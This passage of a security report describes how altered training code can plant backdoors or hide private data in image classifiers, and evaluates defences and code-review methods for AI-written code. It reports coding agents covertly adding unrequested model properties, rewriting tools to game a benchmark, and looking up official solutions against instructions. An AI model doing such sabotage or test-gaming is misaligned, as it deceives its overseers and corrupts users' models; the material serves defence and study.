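Here ℓ_m is the ordinary loss on the real images. The term ℓ_m* is the loss on the copies, which stays high until the model gives them the attacker's label. The optional term ℓ_ev is high when the model shows signs that a backdoor detector looks for. The weights α₀, α₁ and α₂ are nonnegative and add up to 1.

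Suppose the ordinary loss is 0.3 with a weight of 0.7, the backdoor loss is 2.0 with a weight of 0.3, and there is no third term. The combined loss is 0.21 + 0.60 = 0.81. Most of it comes from the backdoor, so the next steps mainly train the model to respond to the trigger. Fixed weights like these could ruin the model's ordinary accuracy, and a blind attacker can't experiment to find better ones. The altered code therefore recalculates the weights during training.

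The main experiment used ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, and a ResNet-18, a smaller model of the same type as the shop's ResNet-50. The attacker's trigger was a nine-pixel pattern, meant to make the model label any picture containing it "hen". The trained model gave that label to 99% of pictures with the pattern, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 65.3% with or without the attack.

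The shop adjusts an existing model instead of training one from scratch, and the attack also worked on models made this way. Changing a single pixel triggered the backdoor 99% of the time, and adding the backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 69.1% to 68.9%. When the trigger was a toy placed in the scene, accuracy fell to 68.7%. A real object is the more worrying trigger for the shop because a customer can put a sticker on a parcel without editing the photograph.

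A backdoor can do more than force one label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to count the faces in a photograph and gave it a hidden second task. When one pixel was switched off, the model identified which of four chosen people was present, with 62% accuracy. Its counting accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%. Another model judged whether film reviews were positive. After the attack, it rated 98% of reviews that mentioned a certain director as positive, so anybody who wrote that name would unknowingly trigger the backdoor.

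The extra calculations take time and memory, but a team would notice only if it already knew how much unaltered code should use on its own hardware. Ordinary software tests did not help, because those in the three most popular PyTorch repositories at the time checked the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contains) but not its value.

### Augmentation, data order and architecture

Training code for image models usually varies the images as it loads them, for instance by rotating or blurring them, so that the model learns to ignore such differences. This is called data augmentation. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) altered an augmentation routine so that whenever it applied a certain change to an image, it also replaced the label with one chosen by the attacker. The stored images and labels were unchanged. When the change was a 45-degree rotation, the trained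 models gave almost every rotated image the attacker's label, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points on three standard datasets. Turning images upside down worked less well. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, that attack succeeded 92% of the time and ordinary accuracy fell by 3.2 points.

Comparing the labels before and after augmentation would expose that edit. Rance and colleagues also built a version that leaves every label correct, using AugMix, a routine that blends several random transformations of an image in random amounts. Their altered routine chose those amounts so that a batch of correctly labelled images changed the model's parameters in nearly the same way as a backdoored batch would have. The trigger then worked up to 95.77% of the time, but accuracy on images without the trigger fell by 4.7 points, and searching for suitable amounts noticeably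 slowed training.

They took the idea from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, who used genuine images without changing them at all. A training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and quite different batches can have similar averages. The altered code therefore looks for the batch of genuine images that minimises

‖∇L(backdoored batch) − ∇L(genuine batch)‖

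where the bars measure the size of the difference. If the difference is small, training on the genuine batch teaches the model roughly what the backdoored batch would have taught it.

The attack's success rate varied. On CIFAR-10, a similar set of pictures in ten classes, a trigger covering about 30% of the picture succeeded 91% of the time when the code could read the model during training, with a standard deviation of 13 points between target classes. When the code had to rely on a substitute model, its best result was 68%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. A pattern of white lines succeeded at most 34% of the time. The attack has to repeat some images and leave others out, so a log of how often the code uses each image might reveal it.

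All these backdoors are stored in the learned parameters, so retraining from scratch with clean code removes them. Retraining doesn't remove a backdoor in the architecture, the part of the code that defines the model's layers and how they connect. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) added a connection that carries the original image past the learned layers to a component near the end of the model. The component adds almost nothing to the calculation until a small checkerboard appears in the image, and then its output is large enough to overwhelm everything else. The backdoor still worked after the researchers discarded all the parameters and retrained the model on a different dataset.

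The attacker can't choose the resulting label, because it depends on what the other layers have learned. In a test on photographs of celebrities, the model identified everyone as Will Smith. In the shop's model, which has only two labels, a sticker might produce "damaged" one week and "intact" after the next retraining.

| Where the edit sits | Data and model | Accuracy with honest code | Accuracy with altered code | Effect of the trigger |
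|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss calculation | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% get the attacker's label |
| Augmentation, labels changed (rotation) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 94.7% | 100% get the attacker's label |
| Augmentation, labels correct (AugMix) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 79.1% | 96% get the attacker's label |
| Data order, code can read the model | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 79.6% | 78.5% | 91% get the attacker's label |
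| Data order, code uses a substitute | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 81.7% | 81.5% | 68% get the attacker's label |
| Architecture | CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 81.4% | 80.2% | Accuracy falls to 10%, the level of guessing |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the experiments used different models and triggers. The architecture result is the best of 50 attempts, which is realistic only if the attacker trains the model and picks which copy to deliver.

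### Random numbers

Training code uses random numbers to set a new model's starting parameters and to shuffle the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with these numbers alone. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, such as requesting a few dollars more, that guarantees approval.

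Whether the bank can discover this depends on what its inspector can access. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a black-box inspector, who can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs, and a white-box inspector, who also has every parameter and all the training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an inspector who can only query the model. The attacker adds a component that responds only to inputs containing a valid digital signature, which nobody can feasibly produce without the secret key. An inspector who can examine the model's internals could look for the extra component.

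Their proof that a backdoor can be hidden from white-box inspectors covers simpler models. One of these is random Fourier features, in which the input first passes through a fixed layer of random numbers and only the part after it is trained. The attacker runs the correct algorithm on the correct data but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

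*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this proof applies only to single-layer networks whose random weights follow a known distribution. It therefore excludes models that start from someone else's trained parameters. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to some deeper networks, though these too must have a first layer of fixed random numbers. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether such a network contains the backdoor. The backdoor lets the attacker change any input a great deal while barely changing the output.

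Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the earlier random Fourier construction, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the secret can find input changes that work better than the backdoor's, so the backdoor gives the attacker no special power.

Neither white-box proof covers the shop's ResNet-50, because its first layer is learned. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for modern networks that defences that inspect the parameters failed to stop in experiments, but it does not fully prove that the backdoor is undetectable. The theory therefore rules out a detector that works on every model, but does not settle how well one could work on the shop's.

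### Private data hidden in the model

Altered training code can also make a model store its training data for the attacker to recover later. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) assumes that the code runs on a secure machine and cannot contact the attacker, who later either obtains the model file or queries the model as an ordinary user.

The attack is simple if the attacker can get the model file. Each parameter has more digits than the model needs, so the training code can overwrite the last ones with compressed training data. Song and colleagues stored about 57 million bits this way, equivalent to 70% of the training set, in classifiers that sort online discussion posts by topic, and read them back without errors. Accuracy went from 80.58% to 80.60% for one type of classifier and from 80.51% to 80.40% for another. Saving the parameters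 with fewer digits, as many teams do to make a model smaller, would destroy most of the hidden data.

Other versions of the attack add a term to the loss that ties the parameters to the private data. A reviewer could easily mistake this term for a regulariser, a standard loss term that keeps a model simple.

If an attacker can only query the model, the altered code can add artificial images to the training data, with labels that encode the private data one bit at a time. The model memorises these images and their labels while learning its real task. The attacker later generates the same images, submits them and reads the data from the labels the model returns. Song and colleagues recovered 17 recognisable faces from a classifier that labelled photographs as male or female. The attack lowered the classifier's accuracy from 97.44% to 96.94%.

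Each face was a 50-by-50-pixel greyscale picture with four bits per pixel, so it took 10,000 queries to recover. A query limit would slow this down a lot, but text can take far fewer queries. If the altered code could read the address labels in the shop's photographs, a 60-character address would take 480 queries at eight bits per character.

The code added about 170,000 artificial images to 57,000 real ones, making the training set four times its proper size. Counting the images in each pass through the data would expose an attack that large, but stealing only a few addresses would add far fewer images.

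Models can also memorise private details when nobody has tampered with the code. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a test in which a team adds made-up secrets to the training data and measures how strongly the model has memorised them. The test estimates accidental memorisation, so it wouldn't reveal data that an attacker had hidden in the last digits of the parameters.

### One per cent of 50,000 photographs

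Suppose the shop trains its classifier on 50,000 photographs. Somebody alters the code that loads them so that it picks 500 photographs labelled "intact", draws a blue sticker on each and changes the label to "damaged". This happens in the computer's memory, so the stored files don't change and their checksums still match. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | Honest code | Altered code |
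|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a sticker and a false label | 0 | 500 (1%) |
| Test accuracy | 94.1%, 94.2%, 94.3%, 94.6% and 94.8% in five runs | 94.2% in one run |
| Intact parcels labelled "damaged" when they have a sticker | 5% | 98% |

Runs of the unaltered code average 94.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 points because each run shuffles the photographs differently. The altered code lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, and one unaltered run had the same score, so nobody would suspect the change from these scores.

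More runs would help, but the shop would need a lot of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points at the usual 5% significance level, it would have to train this many models with each version of the code:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.29² / 0.2² ≈ 33

It would also need a version of the code known to be free of tampering. Real experiments show similar overlap. In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's tests on film reviews, accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack and from 90.4% to 91.2% with it.

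Checking the data that reaches the model takes much less work. If the employee compared 300 randomly chosen photographs and their labels with the stored originals, the chance of including at least one altered example would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A short program could compare all 50,000 labels and find every changed one. Either check has to run after the last step that can alter the data, from a file that the coding agent can't edit. Comparing labels would find nothing if the attacker used a method that keeps them correct. Some legitimate augmentation routines also change labels, which makes a false label harder to spot.

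### How an AI tool could come to write the edit

An attacker could steer a coding agent into making such a change with planted text, or tamper with the agent's LLM beforehand. It would be simpler to publish a useful-looking augmentation library with the edit already inside, as Rance and colleagues suggest, and wait for people or agents to install it. An attacker could publish a backdoored model architecture in the same way. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that people very often copy model definitions from open-source projects, and that even standard designs such as ResNet circulate in slightly different versions. A reviewer who sees an unfamiliar connection in generated code may assume it is one of these harmless differences.

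An AI tool might also create a similar weakness by accident. If it wrote an augmentation routine that rotated only the photographs of damaged parcels, the classifier could learn to treat rotation as a sign of damage. A customer who tilted the camera would then be more likely to get a refund, and a dishonest customer who noticed this could use it as a backdoor.

Some evidence suggests that agents can carry out this kind of sabotage when told to. In *RSI Control*, Zhou and Sehwag (2026) told six leading models, working as coding agents, to give a model they were training a property that its specification didn't ask for. The agents succeeded in 36% of 374 runs while still doing the main task acceptably. Because the researchers gave the instruction openly, the result doesn't show how often text hidden in a README would have the same effect.

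Two other experiments involve tampered tools. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools to score better on a benchmark. When the benchmark's hidden tests required a function that leaks data, the best agent later wrote that function in 12 of 30 new tasks. Agents didn't learn to do this when the tests made the function optional. The backdoor was in ordinary program code, not in a trained model. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tests coding models that contain a backdoor, using triggers placed in real open-source repositories.

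A search found no published experiment in which an attacker got a coding agent to alter a user's loss calculation, data augmentation, data order, architecture or random numbers without the user's knowledge. The claim that AI tools could spread these attacks is therefore an inference from two separate findings, that small edits to training code can corrupt a model and that attackers can influence the code agents write.

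### Ways to find or remove a model backdoor

One approach is to search the finished model for its trigger. Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector, looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give every image the same label. If a very small patch can do this, the model probably has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse clearly detected the basic version of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, so it might also find the shop's sticker if the altered code always drew it in the same place.

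The detector failed once the researchers used the evasion term ℓ_ev. The smallest patch it could find was then larger than in a clean model, and ordinary accuracy had fallen by only 0.9 points. Evading another detector, which examines the part of the image that determines the answer, lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Both detectors are old and newer ones may do better, but an attacker who knows which detector a team uses can train the model to evade it. A search for small patches is also unlikely to find a trigger such as a rotation.

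The attacker also faces limits. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples, as in the example with 500 stickers. Kaneko proved that a defender can learn the rule that sets off such a backdoor if they have the model and as many labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used. This is possible because the defender can take the training procedure that taught the rule to the attacker's model and use it to teach another model. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

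The examples are hard for the shop to get. It might collect some after noticing that many refund claims show a blue sticker, but by then it will have paid the refunds. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors planted through the architecture, the random numbers or direct changes to the parameters.

The shop could instead replace the model without finding the trigger. Rerunning the altered code would recreate the backdoor, so somebody has to train a second model with separately written code or a standard library's routine. Comparing the two models on incoming photographs could then reveal the backdoor. They will disagree on some difficult cases even without one, but if both are highly confident and only the old model labels a parcel as damaged, someone should look at the photograph. The comparison is weak evidence if the same coding agent writes both versions of the training code in the same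 repository, because agents tend to copy existing code.

A backdoor hidden in a model's architecture would carry over to a second model with the same architecture. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested whether backdoors persist by giving backdoored models extra training on a new set of traffic signs. A backdoor learned from false labels faded gradually, and one that an attacker had written directly into the parameters disappeared after one pass through the data, but the architectural backdoor survived. However, an architectural backdoor can be easier to find by reading the code, because it needs a path from the input image to the output that contains no learned parameters. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that no mainstream benchmark labels such hidden structures in detail, so it is hard to tell how well automated tools find them.

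Reviewers can also catch most of the other edits by reading the training code, if they know that a strange loss term or a changed label can be an attack. One exception is an augmentation routine that uses a trained image generator. Rance and colleagues hid a backdoor in the generator's parameters, where a reviewer of its code couldn't see it. That version of the attack was crude, though, and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 16 points or more.

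Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose an automatic check for the loss calculation. An expert approves a record of every operation between the input image and the loss, and the training program compares its own operations with that record at every step. The extra loss terms of a blind backdoor would change the operations and stop the run. The check wouldn't catch the 500 stickers, because the code that loads the photographs runs before the recorded operations begin. The shop would also need the label comparison.

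Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that whoever wants to check the training should supply its random numbers. In the shop's case, the employee could choose the seed, the number from which a program generates all its random numbers, and use the standard library's generator. That takes one or two lines of code, but the employee still has to check that the rest of the training code uses that generator rather than its own.

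## Whether review, scanners and security prompts catch the flaws

A false label or an unrestricted model load does no damage if somebody finds it before the code runs. The shop could have a colleague review the agent's changes, scan them with a security tool, ask the agent to write secure code, attack the finished program in a test, or have a second AI model check the code. Researchers have tested all five methods, though mostly on general software rather than machine learning code.

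### What reviewers accept

Three studies from 2026 drew on the same 33,596 pull requests, which five coding agents (Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) opened in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. The pull requests date from late 2024 to mid-2025, so the agents were much weaker than current ones. Because the studies share their data, they don't confirm each other independently.

In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) picked out 675 pull requests that concerned security, such as fixes for vulnerabilities. They ran Semgrep on each project before and after the change and found that 104 of the pull requests (15%) added at least one new warning.

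The paper's figures show no sign that reviewers filtered out the code Semgrep flagged. Totalled across the five agents, 51 of 354 merged changes (14.4%) had new warnings, compared with 29 of 219 rejected ones (13.2%). If reviewers had been catching these problems, the merged changes would have had fewer warnings. However, a warning isn't a confirmed flaw, and some reviewers may have recognised false alarms.

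The most common warning (36%) was for inefficient regular expressions, text-search patterns that can hang a program on a crafted input. Command injection came second at 13%, and access to files outside the intended folder third at 10%. The first two figures are weak evidence about agents in general, because most of those warnings came from 15 rejected Copilot pull requests. The file-access warnings are more worrying, because at least 57 of the 87 were in changes that reviewers merged. The shop's script for unpacking downloaded photographs could easily contain this flaw.

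Reviewers gave no reason for 39% of the rejections, and another 12% were pull requests closed for inactivity. Rabbi and colleagues sorted the reasons into 14 categories. None is specifically for security flaws, although "introduces bugs" could include some.

Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 security changes by hand in the same collection. Reviewers merged 61.5% of those that were closed, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other changes. Most of the gap disappears when the researchers compare pull requests whose descriptions are similar in length, which they use as a stand-in for size, so the gap is weak evidence that reviewers are stricter with security changes.

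| Length of description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| All | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Reviewers reject long pull requests more often whatever the subject, and three-quarters of the AI-written security changes were long. Reviewers accepted security changes less often than other changes only among long pull requests. Human-written security changes in the same repositories were merged more often, at 79.2%, but that comparison doesn't adjust for length.

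Half of the security pull requests closed within four hours, and half of the others within seven minutes. Among the security pull requests, changes to configuration and compliance settings closed fastest, after a median of 52 minutes, compared with about ten hours for new security features. These times are only a rough guide to reviewers' effort, because a pull request can sit unread for days or get a careful reading in twenty minutes. But a one-line firewall rule can expose an entire training system, and it looks like the kind of change that a reviewer approves quickly.

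Human code isn't necessarily cleaner than code written by AI agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared agents' pull requests with 4,027 human ones from the same repositories, searching the new Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code for eight types of suspicious pattern, including unsafe deserialization. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its pull requests were several times longer than the others. Developers later reverted 6.1% of merged Codex changes, 11.5% of human ones and 14.5% of Devin's, mostly for reasons the study doesn't identify.

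People may also have given the agents easier tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent would write safer code than a person on the same task. It also doesn't show how much of the code anyone read. Only 5% of the Codex pull requests and 51% of the Copilot ones have a record of a formal review, although people may have read some of the others without recording it.

### From the Stanford study to current tools

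Much of the worry about careless users comes from a Stanford University experiment that Perry and colleagues published in 2023. The newsletter article *AI Code Assistants* (2025) summarises it. Forty-seven people solved security-related programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, some of them with an assistant based on an early OpenAI code model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code in four of the five tasks and were more confident that their code was secure.

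Kraishan says this result partly conflicts with the user study by Sandoval and colleagues. Both studies tested assistants that only suggested short pieces of code, so neither result applies directly to agents. The finding about confidence may be less dated, since in the more recent experiment by Ryu and colleagues, only two of 21 ChatGPT users noticed anything odd about code with planted flaws.

### How a scanner matches a dangerous line

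Bandit turns each Python file into a tree in which every function call is an item with a name and arguments. It then applies short tests, called rules, to each item. Rule B614 reports any call to `torch.load` that doesn't set `weights_only=True` and recommends the safetensors format as an alternative.

The rule would have flagged the FastSAM repair in seconds, but it doesn't account for which version of PyTorch will run the call. In a bug report on Bandit 1.8.3, the GitHub user Chris-tpt pointed out that the rule still flagged calls that PyTorch 2.6 had made safer by default. It also flagged torch.jit.load, a separate function that has no weights_only setting.

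| Line in the program | PyTorch version | Bandit's response | How the file loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| `torch.load(path)` | 2.5 | Warning | Without restrictions |
| `torch.load(path)` | 2.6 or later | Warning | With restrictions, by default |
| `torch.load(path, weights_only=False)` | Any | Warning | Without restrictions |
| `torch.load(path, weights_only=True)` | 2.5 | No warning | With restrictions that an attacker can bypass |

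A scanner is good at finding every copy of a known mistake. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) describes a flaw in MONAI, a medical imaging library. One call to torch.load had the safe setting, but the project still loaded other files unsafely, including checkpoints. A reviewer who saw only the repaired line might have thought the problem was solved, but a scan of the whole project would list the remaining calls.

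Another rule, Bandit's *B615*, addresses the attack in which someone replaces the university group's model. It flags Hugging Face downloads that don't specify an exact commit. Even a version label such as "v1.0.0" triggers the warning, because the model's owner can later attach that label to different files.

Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* presents 11 rules that the company wrote for machine learning code in 2022. One of them contains this pattern:

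`numpy.load(..., allow_pickle=$VALUE)`

The three dots match any other arguments, and `$VALUE` matches whatever the programmer wrote after the equals sign. The rule checks whether that value is `True` or a positive number, which Python also treats as true. Another rule lists four PyTorch functions that send objects between the machines in a training job. All four use pickle, which isn't obvious from their names.

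The NumPy rule can miss a dangerous value that isn't written directly in the call. If the shop's program reads the allow_pickle setting from its configuration file, the call contains a variable name instead of the `True` that the rule matches, and Semgrep reports nothing. More elaborate scanners do data-flow analysis, which follows a value from where it enters a program to where the program uses it. They can still lose track of a value that comes from a file or passes through a library they don't scan. A scan of the shop's own code would also miss the unsafe call inside Flair, because it doesn't cover that library's code.

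Scanners for ordinary Python files can't read notebooks directly. A notebook file stores pieces of code as text, mixed with saved outputs, so another tool must extract the code first. Some lines, such as installation commands that begin with an exclamation mark, aren't Python and may stop the scanner from reading the rest. People can also run the pieces in any order, so the saved file may not match what they ran.

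Altered training logic is even harder to detect, because there is usually no dangerous function to look for. Trail of Bits wrote a rule for one training bug, in which several processes loaded images in parallel from the same starting random state and so applied identical random changes to their images. The rule looks for the NumPy function `np.random.randint` inside the part of a dataset class that returns an example, so it would miss the same mistake made with `np.random.uniform`. In the example with 500 blue stickers, the malicious line assigns a label. Legitimate data-loading code does this all the time, so a rule that reported every such line would be useless.

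Good rules are also hard to write. An early version of Kraishan's pattern for unsafe file paths matched ordinary import statements as well, which inflated the count about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected the pattern.

### Asking for secure code

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 142 tasks in each of three programming languages. When the request didn't mention security, the models wrote safe Python code in 9.9% to 33.1% of cases. Adding an instruction to write secure code raised this to between 58.5% and 96.5%.

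The researchers also built BRACE, a system that first asks an LLM which types of flaw could arise in the task. It checks the answers against the CWE catalogue, adds the catalogue's advice on avoiding them, and gives the result to the model that writes the code.

| Model | Safe Python code, plain request | With a general security instruction | With BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 91.6% | 97.2% |
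| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.4% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.5% | 71.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.1% | 96.5% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.6% | 58.5% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.9% | 74.7% | 100% |

The first column makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. The tasks are meant to provoke flaws, and some ask for an unsafe function, so a model that follows the instructions fails. A small AI model scored the code only on whether it looked safe, without checking that the program worked.

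A second benchmark, CWEval, runs the code and tests whether it works and is secure. Xu and colleagues used it with six open-weight models and counted a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts was both working and secure. On average, the models solved 49.7% of tasks with a plain request, 61.9% with a general instruction and 69.6% with BRACE. These gains are much smaller. Someone who takes the model's first answer would do worse than these figures.

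Naming the right risk seems to matter more than the amount of advice. On the first set of tasks, four open-weight models with BRACE wrote safe code 91.2% of the time. With only the identifiers and names of the flaws, the rate was still 88.0%, but with randomly chosen flaws it fell to 44.2%. The shop's employee might do better to write "the model file comes from a stranger and must not be able to run code" than "follow security best practices". But the employee has to know about the risk first, or ask an LLM to list the risks as BRACE does.

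In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2025 on requests more like those that developers write. The 2,700 cases come in pairs, one with the original request and one with security guidance added. Some requests are vague, some leave out where the program will run, and some ask for a feature that conflicts with security, such as turning off certificate checks. Without guidance, every model wrote vulnerable code in more than 56% of cases. Guidance reduced the vulnerability rate by 37% to 45%, depending on the model.

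It helped least when the requested feature conflicted with security. In up to 19% of those cases the code was secure without the guidance and vulnerable with it. This suggests that security prompts can backfire, but chance could explain much of the result. The models answered each request five times with some randomness, so two answers to the very same request could also differ. Before the guidance, 52% of the answers in this group were vulnerable. The net improvement was 12 points, which leaves 40%. If the paired answers were unrelated to each other, the share that went from secure to vulnerable would be

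0.48 × 0.40 = 0.19

or 19%, the rate that Ma and colleagues report. Answers to similar requests probably are related, so some of the regressions may be real, but the figure doesn't show how many.

A security prompt is still worth writing because it takes almost no effort. It can't replace other checks, because the agents in the Endor Labs and ETH Zurich tests wrote insecure code even after similar reminders.

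### Tests that attack the program

In *AuraForge*, Wang and colleagues used two AI agents to write security tests. The first reads the public description of a vulnerability, without seeing the project's code, and lists what an attacker must never be able to achieve and the different ways they might try. The second turns this list into tests that run against the program.

Keeping the first agent away from the code stops the tests from depending on one particular repair. For the Keras flaw, which let a model file run code in safe mode, the developers' test required the program to refuse the file with an error containing the words "arbitrary code execution". One coding agent's version refused the file with a different message, and another's loaded genuine models through a restricted loader and blocked everything else. Both versions stopped the attack but failed the developers' test. They passed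 the *AuraForge* test, which put harmless code in a model file and checked whether it had run.

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on 2,450 working solutions that AI agents had written.

| Tests | Vulnerable solutions rejected | Secure solutions wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the projects' developers | 98.3% | 16.7% |
| Generated by *AuraForge* | 98.6% | 2.8% |

The detection rates are probably too high. When both sets of tests gave the same verdict, the researchers assumed it was correct, so a flaw that both sets missed wasn't counted as a miss. The difference in how often the two sets rejected secure solutions is more convincing, because the researchers settled disagreements by attacking the programs and checked some of the results by hand. Of the 106 secure solutions that the developers' tests rejected, 68 failed because a test required some detail of the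 original repair.

The generated tests accepted 25 vulnerable solutions. In 14 of these, the test could not have detected the flaw, often because it replaced part of the program with a stand-in. The shop could easily make the same mistake, since programmers often replace a slow model download with a fake model in tests. The code that would open a malicious file then never runs.

The shop should also keep its security tests where the coding agent can't change them. *AuraForge* adds its tests only after the agent has finished and discards the agent's edits to test files. This caution seems justified, because Wang and colleagues found that agents looked up the official solution in 16% of 5,174 runs of an existing benchmark, even though they had been told not to.

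Developers can also use these tests to train coding models. Wang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to imitate solutions that passed both the functional and the security tests. The share of tasks with working and secure code rose by an average of 6.2 points across two benchmarks, compared with 4.4 points when they selected the solutions with human-written tests.

With the generated tests, the model solved 11 of 186 Python tasks securely, up from 4, and 7 of 82 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, up from 0. With human-written tests, it solved two fewer on each benchmark. Much of the improvement came from better programming in general. In Python, working solutions rose from 24 to 52, while the share of them that were secure rose only from 17% to 21%.

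### AI reviewers and their own mistakes

An AI reviewer can find a specific flaw in machine learning code, as Copilot did when it flagged the unrestricted loading in FastSAM, but false alarms are a problem. Xu and colleagues tested several checkers on 400 flawed programs and 400 safe ones.

| Checker | Flawed programs caught | Safe programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (static analysis) | 37.5% | 37.0% |
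| ICD (static analysis) | 69.5% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 89.8% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained for this task | 97.0% | 6.0% |

CodeQL flagged safe programs almost as often as flawed ones, so its warnings on this dataset barely helped tell the two apart. The three large models caught about nine in ten flawed programs, partly because they labelled most programs unsafe. The small trained model did far better, but it may have learned to recognise this dataset's typical examples, in which case it would do worse on the shop's code.

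False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, where half of the programs were flawed. Suppose the shop's agents make 1,000 changes and 50 of them contain a flaw. A reviewer with GPT-5.5's rates would catch about 46 of the 50, but it would also flag about 724 of the 950 harmless changes. Only 6% of its warnings would be real, and the employee would soon stop reading them. A newer model might do much better, and so might one that has to explain how an attacker would exploit the flaw. The employee could also ask the model to write an attack test for each warning, which would remove many false alarms without relying on the model's opinion.

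Models often write code with flaws that they can recognise. Sun and colleagues found that models could name the exact flaw in about 70% of the vulnerable code they had just written. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5's share of safe Python code rose from 14% to 96% with only an added instruction to write securely. The model could evidently avoid most of these flaws, but didn't do so without being prompted.

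Models can fix some of the security flaws in their own code. When Xu and colleagues had open-weight models examine and repair their own drafts, 54.9% of the results were safe, compared with 33.9% when the prompt gave a general security instruction and 91.2% when it named the likely flaws before the model started writing. These were small models, and larger ones may be better at repairing their own work. The results are a reason to name the likely flaws at the start and still review the code afterwards, preferably with a different model.

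Suppliers could try to make the safer habit automatic. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, trained one copy of a model on secure code and another on vulnerable code that did the same jobs. They then adjusted the original model's parameters:

W_new = W + (W_secure − W) − θ · (W_vulnerable − W)

The new model moves towards the secure copy and away from the vulnerable one. W stands for the original parameters, and θ sets how strongly to push away from the vulnerable copy. If a parameter is 0.50 in the original, 0.53 in the secure copy and 0.46 in the vulnerable copy, and θ is 0.5, the new value is 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.55.

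Across six open models, the method raised the share of code that was both working and secure by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points. It also helped with types of flaw, such as insecure deserialization, that were missing from the training examples. However, the models were small and the test scenarios were short. The method also requires access to a model's parameters, which customers of Claude or GPT don't have.

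### Matching the check to the flaw

The table applies these and earlier sections' results to the shop. Many entries are inferred from how a check works rather than measured directly.

| Flaw | Human review | Scanner | Security prompt | Attack test | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model loading | If the reviewer knows the setting | Yes, in the shop's own Python files | Likely, if it names the risk | Yes, with a harmless test file | Yes in the FastSAM case |
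| Model revision not fixed | If the reviewer knows the risk | Yes | If it asks for an exact revision | Only if the test replaces the model | Untested |
| Password in the code | Yes, in a short file | Yes, for common formats | Likely | No | Likely |
| File access outside the intended folder | Often missed | Common patterns only | Likely, if it names the risk | Yes, for the paths it tries | Likely, with false alarms |
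| Service open to anyone | Hard, because the settings are in several files | Yes, with a configuration checker | Often | Yes, by connecting from outside | Untested |
| Invented or hijacked package | Rarely | No, unless it checks packages too | Little effect | Too late, because installation runs the code | Untested |
| False labels or an altered loss | If the reviewer reads the arithmetic | Only with a rule for that exact change | Little use against a deliberate attack | Yes, by comparing labels; the loss needs its own check | Untested |
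| Backdoor in a downloaded model | No | No | No | Only if the test contains the trigger | No, if it reads only code |

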